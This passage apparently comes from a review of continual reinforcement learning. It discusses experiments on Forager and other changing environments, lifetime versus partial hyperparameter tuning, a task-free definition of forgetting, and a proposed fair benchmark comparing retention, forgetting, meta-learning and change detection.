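In one experiment by Keplinger and colleagues, an agent had to balance a pole on a cart while the pole's mass kept changing. Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating possible actions in a model, earned a reward of 703 per episode when notified of the changes and 149 when not. DDQN, a variant of DQN that does not plan, earned 101 and 96. AlphaZero, which combines tree search with a trained network, did worse with notification, earning 204 compared with 251 without it. The researchers trained all the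 agents in fixed versions of the environments before testing them in changing ones, so the results show the value of an accurate model for planning more than the value of continued learning.

### Forager's unending stream of tasks

In Forager, an agent collects mushrooms in a grid world that wraps around at the edges, and it sees only nearby squares. In one version, two regions contain mushrooms of the same two colours, and the reward for each colour depends on the region. The rewards change without warning every 250,000 steps, so the agent has to move to the other region and look for the other colour.

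Tang and colleagues turned off learning in some agents halfway through a run to find out whether they still depended on it. Those agents' rewards fell because DQN and PPO could then forage well only in the region that had been profitable when learning stopped. Splitting values into permanent and transient parts, which had helped in Anand and Precup's grid world, did not improve DQN here. Adding a fading record of recent rewards to the agent's input helped both algorithms. A recurrent version of PPO did best, performing nearly as well as a search program that had access to the whole map and all the rewards.

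A harder version has an endless supply of new tasks. Each of four regions has its own species of mushroom, with a random colour and a reward that fluctuates over time. Every 100 steps, a signal appears for 10 steps to show which region is currently best. Once the agent has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one species, that species dies out and another with a new colour and new rewards replaces it.

Every version of PPO that Tang and colleagues tried on this task stopped improving early in runs of 10 million steps. The best version, which combined a recurrent network with the record of recent rewards, did only slightly better than the others. A simple search program with the same narrow view outperformed them all, although it had access to the current rewards.

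This result shows that current agents cope poorly with constant novelty, but it does not show whether retention makes them worse. Tang and colleagues left out EWC and similar methods because these need task boundaries. The extinction rule also complicates comparisons between agents, because better agents get a harder test. An agent that eats twice as many mushrooms faces new species twice as often.

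### Tuning over the agent's whole lifetime

Researchers usually try many hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate or replay buffer size) over a full run, then report the run with the best ones. Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody can do this for an agent that will face an unknown future. They propose tuning on only the first $k$ percent of a run, then fixing the best settings and running new agents for the full length.

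In one test, a DQN agent moved a paddle to catch falling objects, and two of its inputs swapped places every 10,000 steps. Full runs lasted 10 million steps, but tuning on the first 1% covered only 100,000 steps and about ten swaps. Agents tuned this way did well at first and then collapsed, whichever of three criteria the researchers used to pick the settings. The short tuning led to a learning rate of 0.001, compared with 0.0001 for tuning on the full run. The same collapse occurred in a pole-balancing task that never changed, so unfamiliar changes were not the only cause.

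The tuning period can also be too short to contain a change. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk for the first half of a run and gallop for the second. Mesbahi and colleagues tuned SAC on 1% of the run, all of it walking. The tuned agent learned to walk faster than one with standard settings, then learned almost nothing after the switch to galloping.

The 2025 version of *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning* reports that all the algorithms were equally successful when tuned over a whole lifetime, but recent continual-learning algorithms beat standard ones when tuned over only part of it. A benchmark that allows lifetime tuning can therefore hide the differences it is meant to measure.

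Lifetime tuning also leaks information about the change points. A researcher who tries ten step sizes on the full run will find one that suits the size and spacing of its changes, even if the agent never receives a change signal. This makes fixed-rate forgetting look better than it would in deployment. It can also inflate EWC's results, because the researcher learns how strong a penalty still lets the agent learn later tasks. Tang and colleagues tuned Forager's agents on 10% of a run for this reason, whereas Continual World chooses settings by performance at the end of the sequence.

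It is not obvious how long limited tuning should last. Mesbahi and colleagues suggest letting the agent encounter some of the changes but not all, and found that the minimum tuning needed for good performance depends on both the agent and the environment. Behdin and colleagues prefer agents that adjust their own settings during deployment.

### Defining forgetting without tasks

A lower score on an old task can mean either that an agent lost knowledge or that it correctly revised it. If an action that earned +1 now earns −1, an agent that learns this will fail a retest under the old rewards. The LoCA test avoids this problem by testing agents only on what is true after the change. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting without using tasks or scores.

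Their definition compares a learner's predictions before and after it trains on data drawn from those same predictions. Such data contain nothing new to the learner, so if its predictions shift on average, the update must have lost something. Let $q$ be the learner's predictions about the future, and let $q^*_k$ be its average predictions after $k$ such simulated updates. Its propensity to forget at time $t$ is

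$$\Gamma_k(t) = D\big(q \,\|\, q^*_k\big)$$

where $D$ is a measure of the difference between distributions, such as the KL divergence.

A learner whose count is equivalent to 8 heads and 2 tails predicts heads with a probability of 0.8. It simulates one toss and adds the result to its count. The prediction rises to 9/11 after heads, which has an 80% chance, and falls to 8/11 after tails. The average prediction is still exactly 0.8, so the learner has forgotten nothing. Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian learners never forget in this sense, even if their model of the world is wrong. A second learner updates its count in the same way but then moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards 0.5. Its average prediction after the simulated toss is 0.77, so it forgets.

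This definition separates forgetting from justified updating: a long run of real tails would change the first learner's prediction a great deal, and none of that change would count as forgetting. But because the definition makes no reference to the environment, it treats valid and stale knowledge alike. If someone has swapped the coin for a fair one, the second learner's drift towards 0.5 brings its prediction closer to the truth but still counts as forgetting. A learner that ignores all new data gets a perfect score of zero.

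Liu and colleagues object to keeping knowledge that no longer helps, so a low propensity to forget does not address their objection. Researchers would also have to check whether the knowledge the learner lost was still true. Sanati and colleagues themselves found that small networks learned a fixed regression task most efficiently with a moderate amount of forgetting.

Avoiding forgetting also doesn't have to slow adaptation. A Bayesian learner that assumes the coin never changes would need many tosses to abandon its estimate of 0.8. A learner that allows for a swap, as MOCA allows for a new task, could soon give the old tosses little weight. By the proof's logic, that should count as justified updating.

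### A fair comparison

None of the three benchmarks has yet compared all four positions under the same conditions. Continual World includes retention methods but signals every change to the agent. Forager does not signal changes, but it leaves out most retention methods. NS-Gym's experiments mainly tested planners.

A fair test would start from one base agent with a fixed network and amount of memory, and add one mechanism at a time: protection of old knowledge, steady forgetting, meta-learned starting weights, or a change detector with a response. Every version would get the same total computation and experience, including what meta-learning uses beforehand. Versions without meta-learning could use that part of the budget for ordinary training on the same preparatory tasks.

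The researchers would then vary three features of the environment independently:

| Feature | Possible settings |
|---|---|
| Share of changes that bring back an earlier condition | None, half, all |
| Size of each change | Small, medium, large |
| Information about changes | None, the time, the time and the new condition |

That makes 27 combinations. Running five versions of the agent ten times on each combination would take 1,350 runs. Forager can simulate up to 100,000 steps per second, so simulating the environment for a run of 10 million steps could take under two minutes, though the agent's own learning would take longer.

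NS-Gym offers a way to measure the size of a change by running several policies that worked well before it and recording how much reward they lose afterward. Recurrence is harder to isolate because a stream without repeats needs more conditions than one that cycles through three, and the extra conditions might be harder or closely resemble earlier ones. Researchers could draw all the conditions from one family, check their difficulty with agents trained from scratch, and set a minimum distance between any two. They should also fix the times of the changes in advance so that better agents do not face more changes.

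Some changes should require a different action in a situation that looks the same as before, because protected weights are most likely to hinder adaptation in those cases. Researchers should choose all settings on separate, shorter streams. The main score would be reward earned throughout the run. Researchers could measure retention separately by testing frozen copies of the agent under earlier conditions, so that the tests would not affect its learning.

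For each combination, the effect of protection is

$$E = R_{\text{protected}} - R_{\text{base}}$$

If protection hurts because the knowledge it preserves is stale, $E$ should be negative when old conditions never return, fall further as changes grow larger, and rise as more of the old conditions come back. If $E$ is equally negative whether or not they return, protection more likely hurts because it restricts all new learning. If the agent with a change detector does well only when it is given the change points, its response to changes works but its detector needs improving.
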